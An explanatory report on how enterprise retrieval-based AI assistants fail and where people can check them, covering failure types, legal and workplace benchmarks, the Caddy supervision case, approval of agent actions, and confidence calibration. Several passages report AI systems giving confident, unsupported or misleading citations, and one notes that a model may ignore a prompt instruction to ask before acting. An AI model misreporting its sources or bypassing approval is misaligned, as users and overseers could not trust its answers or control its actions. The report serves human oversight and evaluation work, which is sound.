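# Human judgment and review in enterprise AI systems that answer questions from internal knowledge

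## How do these systems answer a question, and where do they go wrong?

A knowledge assistant is an AI system that answers questions by searching an organisation's own documents and writing a reply from them. Employees ask it questions they would otherwise take to a colleague or a help desk, such as what the travel policy allows, how to report a security incident, or which template a contract needs. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025), a guide to running such systems, cites research that finds the technique in 60% of enterprise systems that combine a large language model with other software.

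These systems sometimes give wrong answers that read as smoothly as right ones, so organisations involve people in the process. Someone can check an answer before the employee sees it, take over a question the system handles badly, or correct the document that caused the mistake. Which of these helps depends on where the mistake arose.

### From documents to a reply

Before anyone asks a question, software collects the organisation's documents and splits each into passages, so that a search for one rule does not return a whole handbook. It then indexes the passages. One kind of index records which words occur where, like the index at the back of a book. Another kind uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a separate model produces, one for each passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.

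When the asker (the employee who asks the question and uses the answer) types a question, the software turns it into an embedding too and looks for the passages with the closest embeddings. A common measure of closeness treats the two embeddings as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. A value near 1 means the texts are probably about the same thing. Many systems also run a keyword search. A further step reorders the candidates and removes duplicates. This whole search step, called retrieval, selects passages from the document store for the language model to read.

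A filter also has to remove passages that the asker has no right to open. Xu and colleagues describe such controls, which withhold or mask retrieved text before it reaches the model. The software then puts the remaining passages, perhaps ten of them, into a prompt with the question, and the language model writes a reply with links to its sources.

Older systems go through these steps once, while newer ones can repeat them. *Orchestrating Specialized Agents for Trustworthy Enterprise RAG* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the software company Atlassian. Given a complex request, the system asks clarifying questions, drafts a plan the user can edit, searches, compares the evidence with each part of the plan, and searches again where the evidence is thin. Simple factual questions still get a single pass. Some assistants can also act, for instance by booking an employee's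 leave as well as explaining the leave rules.

More searching does not always give better answers. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) used about 500,000 documents generated for a fictional company to compare a single keyword search with an agent that could explore the folders for up to ten minutes per question. The agent's replies covered more of the required facts (61.1% against 56.0%), but fewer of its replies were correct (60.6% against 68.8%).

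### Seven failures

In a hypothetical case, an employee asks in October 2026 how many days of unused leave carry over to next year. The document store holds a 2024 policy that allows 10 days and the 2026 policy that replaced it, which allows 5. It also holds an exception for one country, but the employee doesn't have permission to open that document. The right answer is 5 for most staff and whatever the exception provides for staff in that country. Even in this small case, the system can fail in seven different ways.

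A *missing document* is one that nobody put into the store. Suppose the HR department had announced the 5-day limit only in a meeting. No search could find it, and the best reply would be an abstention, which states that the system lacks the information to answer.

An *outdated document* is one that a later rule has replaced, like the 2024 policy. Often nothing on its pages marks it as old. The test set in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recreates this situation with workplace documents that give a formerly correct answer. Each document's date is the only clue that its answer no longer holds.

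*Conflicting documents* give different answers to the same question. If both policies reach the model, it has to choose between 10 and 5. Here the dates show which policy applies. If the 2026 policy contradicted a managers' handbook from the same month, the dates wouldn't help, and someone would have to ask the content owner, the person responsible for keeping a given document correct and current.

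The country exception is in a *document closed to the asker*. The permission filter removes that document, so the model receives only the general policy and answers 5 days. An employee in the excepted country gets a wrong answer with no sign that anything is missing. This failure is hard to repair because every component worked as designed, and switching off the filter would be worse.

Sometimes the search misses the right document even though it is in the store and the asker has access to it. This failure is a *relevant passage not retrieved*. If the 2026 policy speaks of "transferring annual holiday" while the 2024 policy has the words "unused leave" and "carry over", the older text may well rank higher for a question that uses those words. Sun and colleagues wrote 125 questions with this kind of roundabout wording. Keyword search found 43% of the documents needed, while embedding search,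 which is meant to match meaning rather than wording, found only 25%. They suggest this is partly because developers train embedding models on public text, which contains little of a company's in-house vocabulary.

In the writing step, the system can add a *claim the passages do not support*. For example, the policy allows 5 days, but the reply adds that the company pays out the rest in December and links to the policy, which contains no such statement. The error is easy to miss because the link works and the document is real. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports this error in a pilot on real internal documents at Bloomberg. It also occurs in court cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

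Finally, the system can *misread the question*. An employee who means annual leave may get a reply about parental leave, or one that gives next year's entitlement instead of the carry-over. In Atlassian's own deployments, You et al. found that users seldom phrase requests precisely, and that a system can then answer the wrong question with full confidence.

These failures can combine, and the asker cannot tell from the reply alone which ones occurred. The system might answer "10 days" because nobody uploaded the 2026 policy, because the search missed it, or because the model received both policies and used the wrong one. Uploading the new policy fixes the first problem, improving the search fixes the second, and retiring the old policy fixes the third.

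### Grounded and still wrong

A reply is grounded when the retrieved passages support it, but a grounded reply can still be wrong. Suppose the assistant replies that 10 days carry over and links to the 2024 policy. That policy does say 10 days, but it is no longer in force. A reviewer who only compares the reply with its source will approve it. To catch the error, the reviewer has to check whether the source is still in force, which usually takes more knowledge. A reply can also be correct but not grounded, as when the assistant gives the current figure of 5 days but links to the 2024 policy.

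*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from legal research. In a trial run before the main study, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current law, although the US Supreme Court had overruled the case behind that test in 2022. The answer linked to a different case that described the old test. That case was real, and no court had overturned it.

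Magesh and colleagues call a reply grounded only if its source is the law that governs, so a faithful quotation from an overruled case fails. Computer scientists usually ask only whether the reply matches the passages the system was given. This narrower sense is more useful for planning human review because it separates checking the reply against its source from checking whether the source is valid.

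### How often the answers are wrong

The Stanford-led study is now dated, but it set the pattern for later tests. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial legal research assistants. They registered the questions publicly beforehand to guard against accusations of picking ones the tools got wrong, and graded the replies by hand. A reply counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of questions and Westlaw on 42%. Ask Practical Law AI failed to give a complete answer to more than 60%. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents, but vendors had advertised "hallucination-free" citations.

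The causes varied by product. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated replies from Lexis+ AI, and sources that did not apply, such as overruled cases or those from the wrong jurisdiction, contributed to 38%. For Westlaw, the most common cause was faulty reasoning about the retrieved text, at 61%. So two tools with the same basic design can need different fixes. The questions were deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues warn against treating their figures as the error rate in everyday use.

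Later results look better. In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI published a test of four products on 200 US legal research questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports that the products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy on the questions they answered. ChatGPT, searching the open web, scored 80%, about the same as the specialist tools. Lawyers working without generative AI scored lower than all four products, though Vals AI thinks they lost points because their answers were shorter.

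The step from 65% to 80% does not measure a year's progress, because the questions and scoring differed and none of the three products from the 2024 study took part. The trade-press report *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* mentions their absence in its headline. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and Vals AI discloses a customer relationship with at least one participant. Scores were 14 points lower on average on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction's law, and a leave policy with a country exception poses a smaller version of the same problem.

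Both of these studies used public law. Two tests from 2026 use material closer to internal documents, and both simulate the workplace. For *MMEnterprise-Bench*, published in October, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated 7,140 chat messages, emails, notes, slides and figures for 30 invented projects. People in these projects make mistakes and correct them, and the old versions stay in the store. Ten models answered 1,613 questions from either 10 or 50 retrieved records. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

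| Model | All questions, 10 records | All questions, 50 records | Sources conflict, 10 | Sources conflict, 50 | Value at a given time, 10 | Value at a given time, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.6 | 68.0 | 36.3 | 55.2 | 32.5 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.6 | 63.9 | 28.8 | 46.7 | 30.2 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38.6 | 50.3 | 22.6 | 35.8 | 20.3 | 38.7 |

Much of the trouble comes from the search. When it retrieved 10 records, they contained only 41% of the evidence the questions needed, and 50 records contained 57%. With 100 records, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, reached 75.9%. The weakest models gained little or nothing from the extra records.

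If the store held only the 2026 policy, the leave question would be one of the easy ones, which need only a single text record. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 83.3% of those correctly, even with 10 records. If the store also held the 2024 policy, the question would fall into the conflict group, where the model answered 36.3% correctly. That figure is probably too low for two clearly dated policies, since many of the benchmark's conflicts run through chains of corrections across chats, notes and revised files. But accuracy still seems likely to drop, which suggests that retiring old documents may improve accuracy as much as a better model would.

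Sun and colleagues got a much better result on questions about conflicting documents. With keyword search and the model GPT-5.4, 90% of the answers were correct, but there were only 20 questions, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. They built the conflicts from pairs of near-identical documents with a few facts changed, which is simpler than a series of revisions. The same set-up scored 40% on questions that required finding every relevant document. Results from the two benchmarks also differ on how reliably models report that the documents hold no answer.

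Both tests have weaknesses. A language model graded the answers in both, and in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten being tested. Most of the team behind EnterpriseRAG-Bench works at Onyx, an AI software company. Generated documents also differ from real ones. Sun and colleagues concede that their simulated chat threads stay on topic, which real ones rarely do.

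They used generated documents because no company could publish a real collection of that size without breaching confidentiality. Published results on real internal documents therefore tend to come from the companies that built the system, as with the Bloomberg pilot, which mainly measured citations rather than whether the answers were right. In Atlassian's test, which also used internal documents, You and colleagues scored the quality of long reports against human-written ones, so the results don't show how often the system would wrongly answer a question like the one about leave.

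## At which points can a person check or correct the system?

A person can check or correct the system at six points. The people who can do so are, in chronological order, the content owner, an expert who tests the system before release, an approver who must accept or edit an answer before the asker sees it, the asker, an expert who receives escalated questions, and an auditor who samples past answers. Escalation means passing a question, with what the system has found, to a person who will answer it. An HR specialist might well own the leave policy, test the assistant and answer escalated questions, but each role shows them different information, so they can notice different mistakes.

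### Before a question arrives

The *content owner* sees the documents but not the questions or replies. In the leave case, the owner can retire the 2024 policy when the 2026 policy takes effect, which corrects every later answer that would have relied on the old figure. The owner can also write down a rule that HR has only announced in meetings. This work grows with the number of documents rather than the number of questions, and nobody asking a question has to wait for it.

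The content owner can even address the country exception by adding a sentence to the general policy saying that some countries have a different limit and that staff there should ask HR. This warns everyone without revealing the terms of the exception (assuming its existence isn't confidential too). Conflicts between documents from different departments are harder to find, since the owner of the leave policy may never read the managers' handbook. The owner also doesn't see failed searches, unsupported claims or misread questions.

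The *tester* asks questions with known answers and compares the replies. If the software also displays the retrieved passages, the tester can see whether a wrong "10 days" came from the search or from the model's choice between two policies. In principle, testing can expose all seven failures, but the results depend on the tester's account and wording. A tester logged in with an HR account can probably open the country exception, so the system finds it and answers correctly, but an employee without access will still get the wrong answer after release. The tester therefore has to repeat the questions from an ordinary employee's account, using the words employees would use instead of the policy's wording. Even these tests can't catch a policy that goes out of date afterwards.

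Expert review can reveal problems that a detection rate misses, as it did for Medguard, a research project on AI checks of medicine prescriptions. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team that builds AI tools for public services, ran Medguard on real patient data, and experts reviewed 277 cases. i.AI reports in *Building better frontline services* that the AI detected every known prescribing problem but raised false alarms in 17% of patients. It both found all the relevant problems and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of cases. Its main weakness was reasoning about the individual patient's context, rather than medical knowledge. Medguard wasn't a knowledge assistant, but a test of one could be misleading in the same way if it measured only whether the system found the right document.

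### Once a question arrives

The *approver* sees the question, the draft and its sources. They can catch the invented December payout by comparing each claim with its source passage. To catch most other failures, they need to know the rule already. An approver who remembers that the limit changed this year will notice "10 days", whatever caused the error, but others will probably approve it because the draft matches its source. The approver can also judge what the asker meant only from the wording of the question. If an employee typed "leave" but meant parental leave, the approver may carefully check an answer to the wrong question. An approver who can open the country exception also has to avoid disclosing its contents when editing the draft.

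Approval at this point usually takes the most time, because the approver spends time on every question and every asker has to wait. For example, 3,000 questions a month at two minutes each would take 100 hours of the approver's time.

The *asker* knows what they meant, so they are the most likely to notice a reply about the wrong kind of leave. They can also open the link and look for the payout. But they asked because they didn't know the answer, so they have little to compare the reply with. In *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), which concerns the UK's Department for Education, the digital agency dxw expects users to recognise inaccurate answers, but also finds that an AI agent saves no time on simple queries if staff can already recall the right response. This suggests that the people best able to check a simple answer are often those who least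 need to ask for it.

The *expert who receives escalated questions* sees what the system found and works out the answer. They can phone a colleague about a missing rule, decide which of two policies applies, or ask the employee what they meant. Only some questions reach this expert, which keeps the cost down, though these questions are likely to take longer to answer. A question can be escalated because the employee doubts the answer or because the answer has a low confidence score, a number meant to indicate how likely it is to be correct. The expert never sees a wrong answer that the system gave with no sign of trouble, and the country exception may well cause neither doubt nor a low score.

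The *auditor* reads a sample of past answers days or weeks later. They have time to look up the current rule. With access to all documents, they can also repeat the search without the permission filter and find that the country exception would have changed the answer. By then the employee may have acted on it. The auditor may also miss rare errors. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, a random sample of 50 will more often than not contain no wrong answers.

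Auditors can look for patterns as well as single errors. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) separates the review of individual outputs from supervision over time. In this approach, supervisors track how often the software raises alerts and whether reviewers keep overriding it for the same reason. For instance, if reviewers correct answers about leave every week, the documents probably need attention.

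The table compares the six positions. "Can detect" means that the person has enough information to notice the failure, though they may still miss it.

| Position | Sees | Main cost | Can detect | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content owner | Documents, but no questions or replies | Regular upkeep; no wait for askers | Missing and outdated documents; conflicts within their own area; closed documents that alter a general rule | Passages not retrieved; unsupported claims; misread questions |
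| Tester | Test questions, replies and retrieved passages | Expert time before release and after major changes | All seven failures, on the questions tested | Documents that become outdated later; closed documents, if the test account has wide access |
| Approver | Every question, draft and source | Time on every question; every asker waits | Unsupported claims; with knowledge of the rule, also missing, outdated or conflicting documents and passages not retrieved | Misread questions; closed documents, unless they know of the exception |
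| Asker | The reply and the sources they may open | A little time on each reply | Misread questions; unsupported claims, if they open the source | Missing, outdated, conflicting or closed documents; passages not retrieved |
| Expert on escalated questions | Escalated questions and what the system found | Time on a share of questions; those askers wait | All seven failures, on the questions escalated | Any failure in an answer the system gave itself |
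| Auditor | A sample of past questions, replies and passages | A set number of hours; no wait for askers | Most failures in the sample, including closed documents | Rare errors; misread questions, unless the asker's next message reveals them |

### Caddy and its supervisors

Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales, chose to have a person approve its AI assistant's answers before they reach users. Trainee advisers used to message a supervisor when a client's case was too hard, but as demand grew, there were too few experienced supervisors to reply quickly. The offices in Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford, later working with i.AI, developed an assistant called Caddy to draft the replies.

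Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how supervisors check answers drafted by Caddy, the charity's AI assistant. The adviser types a question into the office chat software. Caddy searches two trusted websites, the government's GOV.UK and the charity's own knowledge base, and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor edits the draft if necessary and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. If the supervisor approves, the adviser receives the answer with any context the supervisor has added, and explains it to the client. If the supervisor rejects the draft, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to i.AI's user guide, *Introducing Caddy*.

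The supervisor and the adviser can check different things. The supervisor probably knows the rules better, while the adviser has heard the client and can notice when an answer doesn't fit the case. The charity also didn't have to create a new job, because supervisors were already answering these questions before Caddy took over the research and typing.

i.AI's project page, *Caddy*, reports initial results from a randomised controlled trial. Supervisors could pass 80% of the drafts to advisers without revision, and a validated reply took about four minutes. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results came from over 1,000 calls. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they felt confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's issue.

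These results are encouraging for a working service, but they don't show how often the advice was right. Stanford Law School writes that Caddy gave correct answers eight times out of ten, but the 80% is the share of drafts that supervisors passed unchanged. If supervisors passed 800 of 1,000 drafts, the pass rate would be 80% whether they had overlooked mistakes in none of those 800, in 40 or in 200. Some of the drafts they edited may also have been correct already but needed a warmer tone or an extra detail about the client's situation.

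i.AI's own guidance invites the same confusion. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) suggests measuring a tool's performance by having one person use it while a supervisor checks the output. That mimics a real office, but if the supervisor's verdict is also the measure of quality, every error the supervisor misses counts as a success. To find those errors, someone else would have to check the approved drafts against the current rules. The confidence figures don't help here either, since an adviser can feel confident about a wrong answer, perhaps more so if a supervisor has approved it.

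The four minutes are elapsed time, which includes generating the draft, any wait for a free supervisor, the review, and the return of the message. A supervisor might read for three minutes in one office and for only 30 seconds in another where drafts wait longer in a queue. The adviser waits equally long in both, but the first office needs six times as much supervisor time. An organisation thinking of copying Caddy needs to know the reading time to work out how many approvers to employ.

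Accounts also differ on what took four minutes and how long it took before. Stanford Law School reports that response times fell from ten minutes to four. In a Sky News story carried by the local station More Radio, the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. A reply can't take as long as the whole call that contains it, so at least one account probably reports one measurement as the other.

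The trial also can't show what the supervisors' approval contributed, because it compared advisers who had Caddy with advisers who didn't. To isolate the effect of approval, i.AI would have needed a third group that received the drafts unreviewed, which it may understandably have thought too risky with real clients. These accounts leave out how many advisers took part and what the supervisors changed. In its post on evaluation, i.AI links to a full report for another of its tools, but for Caddy it links only to a page with "some details".

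Caddy's trial covered six offices. *Building better frontline services*, as archived in July 2026, lists it as live in over 40 local offices, with more than 70 waiting and a goal of reaching all 250. The page reports a 90% approval rating from advisers, which again measures satisfaction. It also says Caddy routes responses for human checks "when needed", whereas the earlier project page said advisers and supervisors always reviewed them. The new wording may just be loose, or some answers may now reach advisers without a supervisor's approval.

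The second reading would fit plans from early 2025. Some advisers had complained of waiting for a supervisor in low-risk cases, and the team was exploring whether experienced advisers could approve answers themselves. It also hoped to build a bank of vetted answers that would need no further review. In *Building Caddy*, published by the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice calls the supervisor a crucial safeguard but expects to automate responses that are consistently correct. The bank would save a lot of repeated work, but if the team chose answers by their approval record, any mistake that supervisors had regularly missed would enter the bank as a vetted answer. Each answer would also need a content owner, because it would go out of date.

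### How to choose a position

An organisation can choose among the six positions by considering how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, who knows enough to notice it, and how long the asker can wait.

Whether a person needs to check an answer before the asker acts on it depends on how much harm a mistake could do and whether it could be reversed. If a mistake does little harm or is easy to correct, finding it afterwards may be enough, and an auditor spends far less time than an approver. Auditing 100 answers a month at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours, compared with 100 hours in the approver example. If a mistake is serious and permanent, an audit can only prevent future ones. Citizens Advice, for example, handles questions about debt, housing and benefits, and Barrett and Beaumont point out in *AI in advice and advocacy* (July 2026) that poor advice in these areas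 can have significant consequences for clients.

Whether an error can be reversed may depend on when it is corrected. An employee who is told "10 days" in October and gets the correct figure in November can still take the extra days off before the year ends. If the correction comes in January, the days may be gone. The same answer therefore needs a faster check in December than in spring.

Some people don't know enough to check an answer. Most employees can't tell that the 2024 policy has expired, so asking them to "verify important information" leaves that error in place. An approver helps only if they know more than the asker or have time to find out more. A help-desk worker who only confirms that the draft matches the linked source delays the answer to do a check the asker could have done. Caddy's supervisors are more useful because they have experience in the subject.

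Whether a person can check an answer before the user sees it depends on how long the answer can wait. A client on the phone may tolerate four minutes. An employee who has just opened a suspicious attachment needs instructions at once, even though the harm could be serious and hard to undo. An expert therefore has to write and test a fixed set of instructions in advance, and the reply should include the security team's phone number. A manager asking whether a contract clause is acceptable can usually wait until the next day, so a lawyer can approve the answer first.

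For the leave question, these criteria favour correction by the content owner, HR. The harm is moderate and usually reversible until the end of the year, and HR can recognise the error while the asker can't. HR should retire the 2024 policy and add the sentence about exceptions. Staff in an excepted country would then know to ask a person, and an occasional audit could find remaining errors. Having someone approve every leave answer would take more work, and the approver would still miss the country exception if they didn't know about it.

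Most organisations will want different arrangements for different subjects. The offices that built Caddy also built Sparky, a chatbot that gives energy advice directly to the public 24 hours a day. According to its nomination in Citizens Advice's *Conference Awards Shortlist 2025* (2025), Sparky answers general questions and passes complex queries from vulnerable people to a trained adviser. This suits a service that has to answer at night, when no supervisor is there to approve drafts. But when Sparky answers directly, no adviser can notice a poor answer before the client receives it, as one could with Caddy. The nomination, which Sparky's own team wrote, gives no figures on how often Sparky fails to pass on a question that needed a person.

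Organisations can also require human approval for only some answers. Jerry and colleagues reject both fully automatic approval and manual review of everything. Their design, developed for written medication instructions, sends a text to a reviewer if, for example, the dosage contradicts the patient's medication data. A leave assistant could hold back any reply that cites a policy older than another one on the same subject. That would catch the 2024 policy if the newer one was in the store, but it would not help with the country exception. Jerry and colleagues have implemented the design but report no user study, so there is no evidence yet of how many errors it would stop.

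### When the assistant can act

A wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it, so that person has a last chance to notice the mistake. Caddy's users have this chance because Caddy sends nothing to clients itself. People lose it when an assistant changes records or sends messages on its own. For example, if an assistant wrongly enters 10 carry-over days in the HR system, the error may reach the payroll software and the manager's holiday planner before the employee has read the reply.

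When the assistant can change records, a person needs to check the change as well as the reply. Suppose an employee with eight unused days asks the assistant to carry over whatever the rules allow. The assistant correctly replies that five days carry over, but enters eight, or enters five in the record of a colleague with the same surname. An approver who read only the reply would miss either error. Before the software makes the change, it should show the approver which employee's record it will alter, the current value, the new value and the rule that permits the change.

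ExecutiveBiz's *Nava Labs Releases Open-Source AI Toolkit to Support Public Benefits Caseworkers* describes a tool from Nava Labs, which builds software for US public benefits programmes. The tool fills in an application form from information already held about the client. A caseworker then validates the entries, checking the form itself rather than a description of what the AI intends to enter.

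Searching and drafting do not need a person's prior approval because they change nothing outside the assistant. The HR system can reverse a leave entry if it keeps the old value and nothing else has used the new one, so a notice with an undo button may be enough. No one can reliably take back an email once it has left the organisation, so a person should approve the recipient and the text before it is sent.

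The asker isn't always the right person to approve an action. An employee can confirm that they want their leave days carried over, but they don't know whether five is the correct limit. If the change depends on a rule the asker can't judge, the request should also go to someone in HR. Approval should cover only the exact change the approver saw. If the assistant later alters the amount or the recipient, the software that carries out the change should refuse it until someone approves the new version. Telling the model in its prompt to ask first is a weaker safeguard than this check, because the model might not follow the instruction.

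## Can the system tell when it does not know?

Users often can't spot a wrong answer, so escalation depends largely on whether the software can flag doubtful answers itself. It can flag some of them. Several signals change when a model is guessing, but none of them changes when the model accurately repeats an expired policy.

### Five signals

*Word probabilities* take the least extra computation of any signal because the language model already produces them. Before writing each token (a word or part of one), the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the reply, or average their logarithms so that long replies don't score lower just for being long. If the model gave "5" a probability of 0.95 in "5 days carry over", no other token was likely in that position. If it gave "5" a probability of 0.52 and "10" a probability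 of 0.44, the reply could almost as easily have contained "10".

These probabilities depend on wording as well as content. "Five days carry over" and "You can keep five days" split the probability between them, so either may score low even if the model gives little probability to any other number. A high score can mislead too. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* points out that a model can write a statistically confident continuation that is invalid.

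*Stated confidence* is a number, such as "90%", that the model writes when prompted for one. This method works with any model, including those whose providers keep the word probabilities private. But the number is itself generated text, and it may not match how often the model's answers are correct.

*Agreement among repeated answers* uses the randomness in how models choose tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, propose putting the same question to the model several times and measuring how far the answers differ in meaning. Software groups replies that mean the same thing, so the two wordings above land in one group. In the simplest version, it then computes

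H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of replies in group i. If all ten replies give 5 days, the entropy is 0. If eight give 5 and two give 10, it is 0.72, and an even split gives 1. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that this measure consistently detected errors better than word probabilities did. It also costs more, because the model has to write every reply.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so asking again may well produce a different one. If the prompt contains only the 2024 leave policy, all ten replies will probably be "10 days", giving an entropy of 0.

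A *sufficiency check* examines the retrieved passages instead of the reply. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they contain enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. A second model can judge this from the question and the passages alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the researchers' hand labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Contradictory passages count as insufficient unless they include information that resolves the contradiction. Two conflicting leave policies should therefore pass the check if they are clearly dated and fail if they are undated.

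The definition deliberately allows the passages to contain a wrong answer, because the software has no correct answer to check against when an employee asks a question. The 2024 policy alone is therefore sufficient, and "10 days" passes.

Failing the check doesn't prove that a reply is wrong either. The leading models in the study correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient passages, and they got some questions wrong even when the passages were sufficient. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with a confidence score to decide which questions the model should answer. This raised the share of its answers that were correct by 2–10%. But their questions came from public test sets, where a model may fill a gap from its training. A model is unlikely to have learned a company's carry-over limit in training, so an organisation would lose fewer correct answers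 by withholding replies that fail the check.

A *claim-support check* compares the finished reply with the passages. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) uses a small model that reads one claim and one passage at a time and estimates whether the passage supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. The software must then combine these estimates, which is difficult. Suppose the reply is "Contractors can carry over five days". One passage gives the five-day limit and looks like strong support, but another is needed to show that the policy covers contractors. If the software takes the highest support score, it overlooks the need for the second passage. If it averages the scores, irrelevant passages can hide a clear contradiction.

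SURE-RAG instead gives a simple classifier several measures, including the strongest support, the strongest refutation and the amount of disagreement. The classifier labels each answer supported, refuted or insufficient, and the system gives an answer only if it is labelled supported and its score is high enough. Qiu and colleagues tested it on 4,026 examples built from public multi-step questions, many with deliberately incomplete or contradictory evidence. When the system answered only the highest-scoring 30% of questions, 16.4% of its answers lacked support, compared with 25.9% for averaging. The advantage disappeared when it answered 70% of questions, with 54.6% of its answers lacking support, compared with 53.5% for averaging.

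The result also depended on the kind of text. SURE-RAG beat GPT-4o as a judge on this constructed test, but GPT-4o was far better at finding unsafe answers on HaluBench, a collection of longer and more natural answers. There, GPT-4o scored 0.74 and SURE-RAG 0.33 on F1, a measure that combines the share of bad answers a checker finds with the share of its alarms that are right. An organisation should therefore test a support checker on its own assistant's replies before relying on it.

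The table applies the five signals to the seven failures.

| Signal | Can reveal | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | Guesses after a missing document or a failed search; some conflicts | Outdated and closed documents; misread questions; unsupported claims in confident wording |
| Stated confidence | The same failures, if the model's number reflects its uncertainty | The same failures, and any guess with a high number attached |
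| Agreement among repeated answers | Guesses and unsupported claims that vary; conflicts or misread questions, if the replies alternate | Outdated and closed documents; any mistake the model repeats each time |
| Sufficiency check | Missing documents and passages not retrieved, unless an older text supplies an answer; unresolved conflicts | Outdated and closed documents; unsupported claims; misread questions |
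| Claim-support check | Unsupported claims, including guesses after a missing document or failed search; conflicts, if both passages are in the prompt | Outdated and closed documents; misread questions; missing documents or passages, if an older text supports the reply |

All five miss outdated and restricted documents because they use only the model, the question and the passages in the prompt. Evidence that the 2024 policy has expired is in a later document or with the content owner. The permission filter could at least record that it removed a relevant passage, and the software could send such questions to HR. But this might reveal to the asker that a restricted document exists.

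### A score can be too high and still be useful

Someone who wants to act on a confidence score needs to know whether the score is accurate and whether it ranks good answers above bad ones. A score can do one without the other. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are correct, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 40 are correct. Both scores are 20 points too high, so the assistant is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence does not match the observed share of correct answers. But the answers with the higher score are still correct much more often.

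The usual measure of ordering is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The example has 110 correct answers and 90 wrong ones, which make 9,900 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 4,200 pairs (70 × 60) and ties in 4,500. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (4,200 + 2,250) / 9,900, or about 0.65. Subtracting 20 points from every score would make the scores perfectly calibrated and leave the AUROC at 0.65. If the assistant gave all 200 answers a score of 55%, the scores would also be perfectly calibrated, because 110 are correct. But the AUROC would be 0.5, and nobody could use the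 scores to decide which answers to check.

Researchers often summarise calibration as expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. The example above has an error of 0.20. For a model answering from retrieved passages, *CalibraRL* (2026) reports an error of 0.318, with many wrong answers above 0.8 confidence. Accuracy still tended to rise with confidence, so the scores were somewhat informative. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) calculates calibration error with ten bands and separately measures whether confidence distinguishes correct decisions from errors.

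Recalibration, which adjusts confidence scores to match past results, can make the scores more accurate without improving how they rank answers. In SURE-RAG (Qiu et al.), recalibration cut the calibration error from 0.030 to 0.020, but the share of unsupported answers among the 30% with the highest scores stayed about the same (16.4% before, 16.7% after).

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. The confidence scores of correct and wrong answers overlap about as much as they do in current models, and the simulation calibrates the scores almost perfectly. The chosen distributions imply an AUROC of about 0.71, and that the system would have to withhold about 40 of the 75 correct answers in every 100 to reduce the wrong ones from 25 to 5. Recalibration cannot avoid that loss, because the scores would still overlap.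 Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on where the organisation sets the threshold, the score below which a question goes to a person.

### When every answer has passed the same checks

Filtering answers before anyone sees them can remove the differences a confidence score relies on. Lee (2026), an independent researcher, describes this problem in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*. The paper's analytics agent answers business questions by writing a database query and returning the result. The software checked each query before running it, for example for columns that no longer exist, and then checked the result, for example for a missing date filter. The first confidence score combined the outcomes of these checks. But every answer that reached the user had passed them, so most answers got the same score and the score couldn't rank them. Of the answers that passed, 14 of 86 were wrong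 during development (16%) and 8 of 24 were wrong on a second set (33%).

Lee then fitted a new score to features that still varied, such as query length and the number of tables joined. On the 37 answers in the final test, it did worse than the score it replaced. Lee compared the two by the average error rate as the system moves from giving only its highest-scoring answers to giving all of them. This average was 0.436 for the new score and 0.164 for the old one. Ranking the answers at random should give about 0.35, the overall error rate, so the new score was apparently worse than having none.

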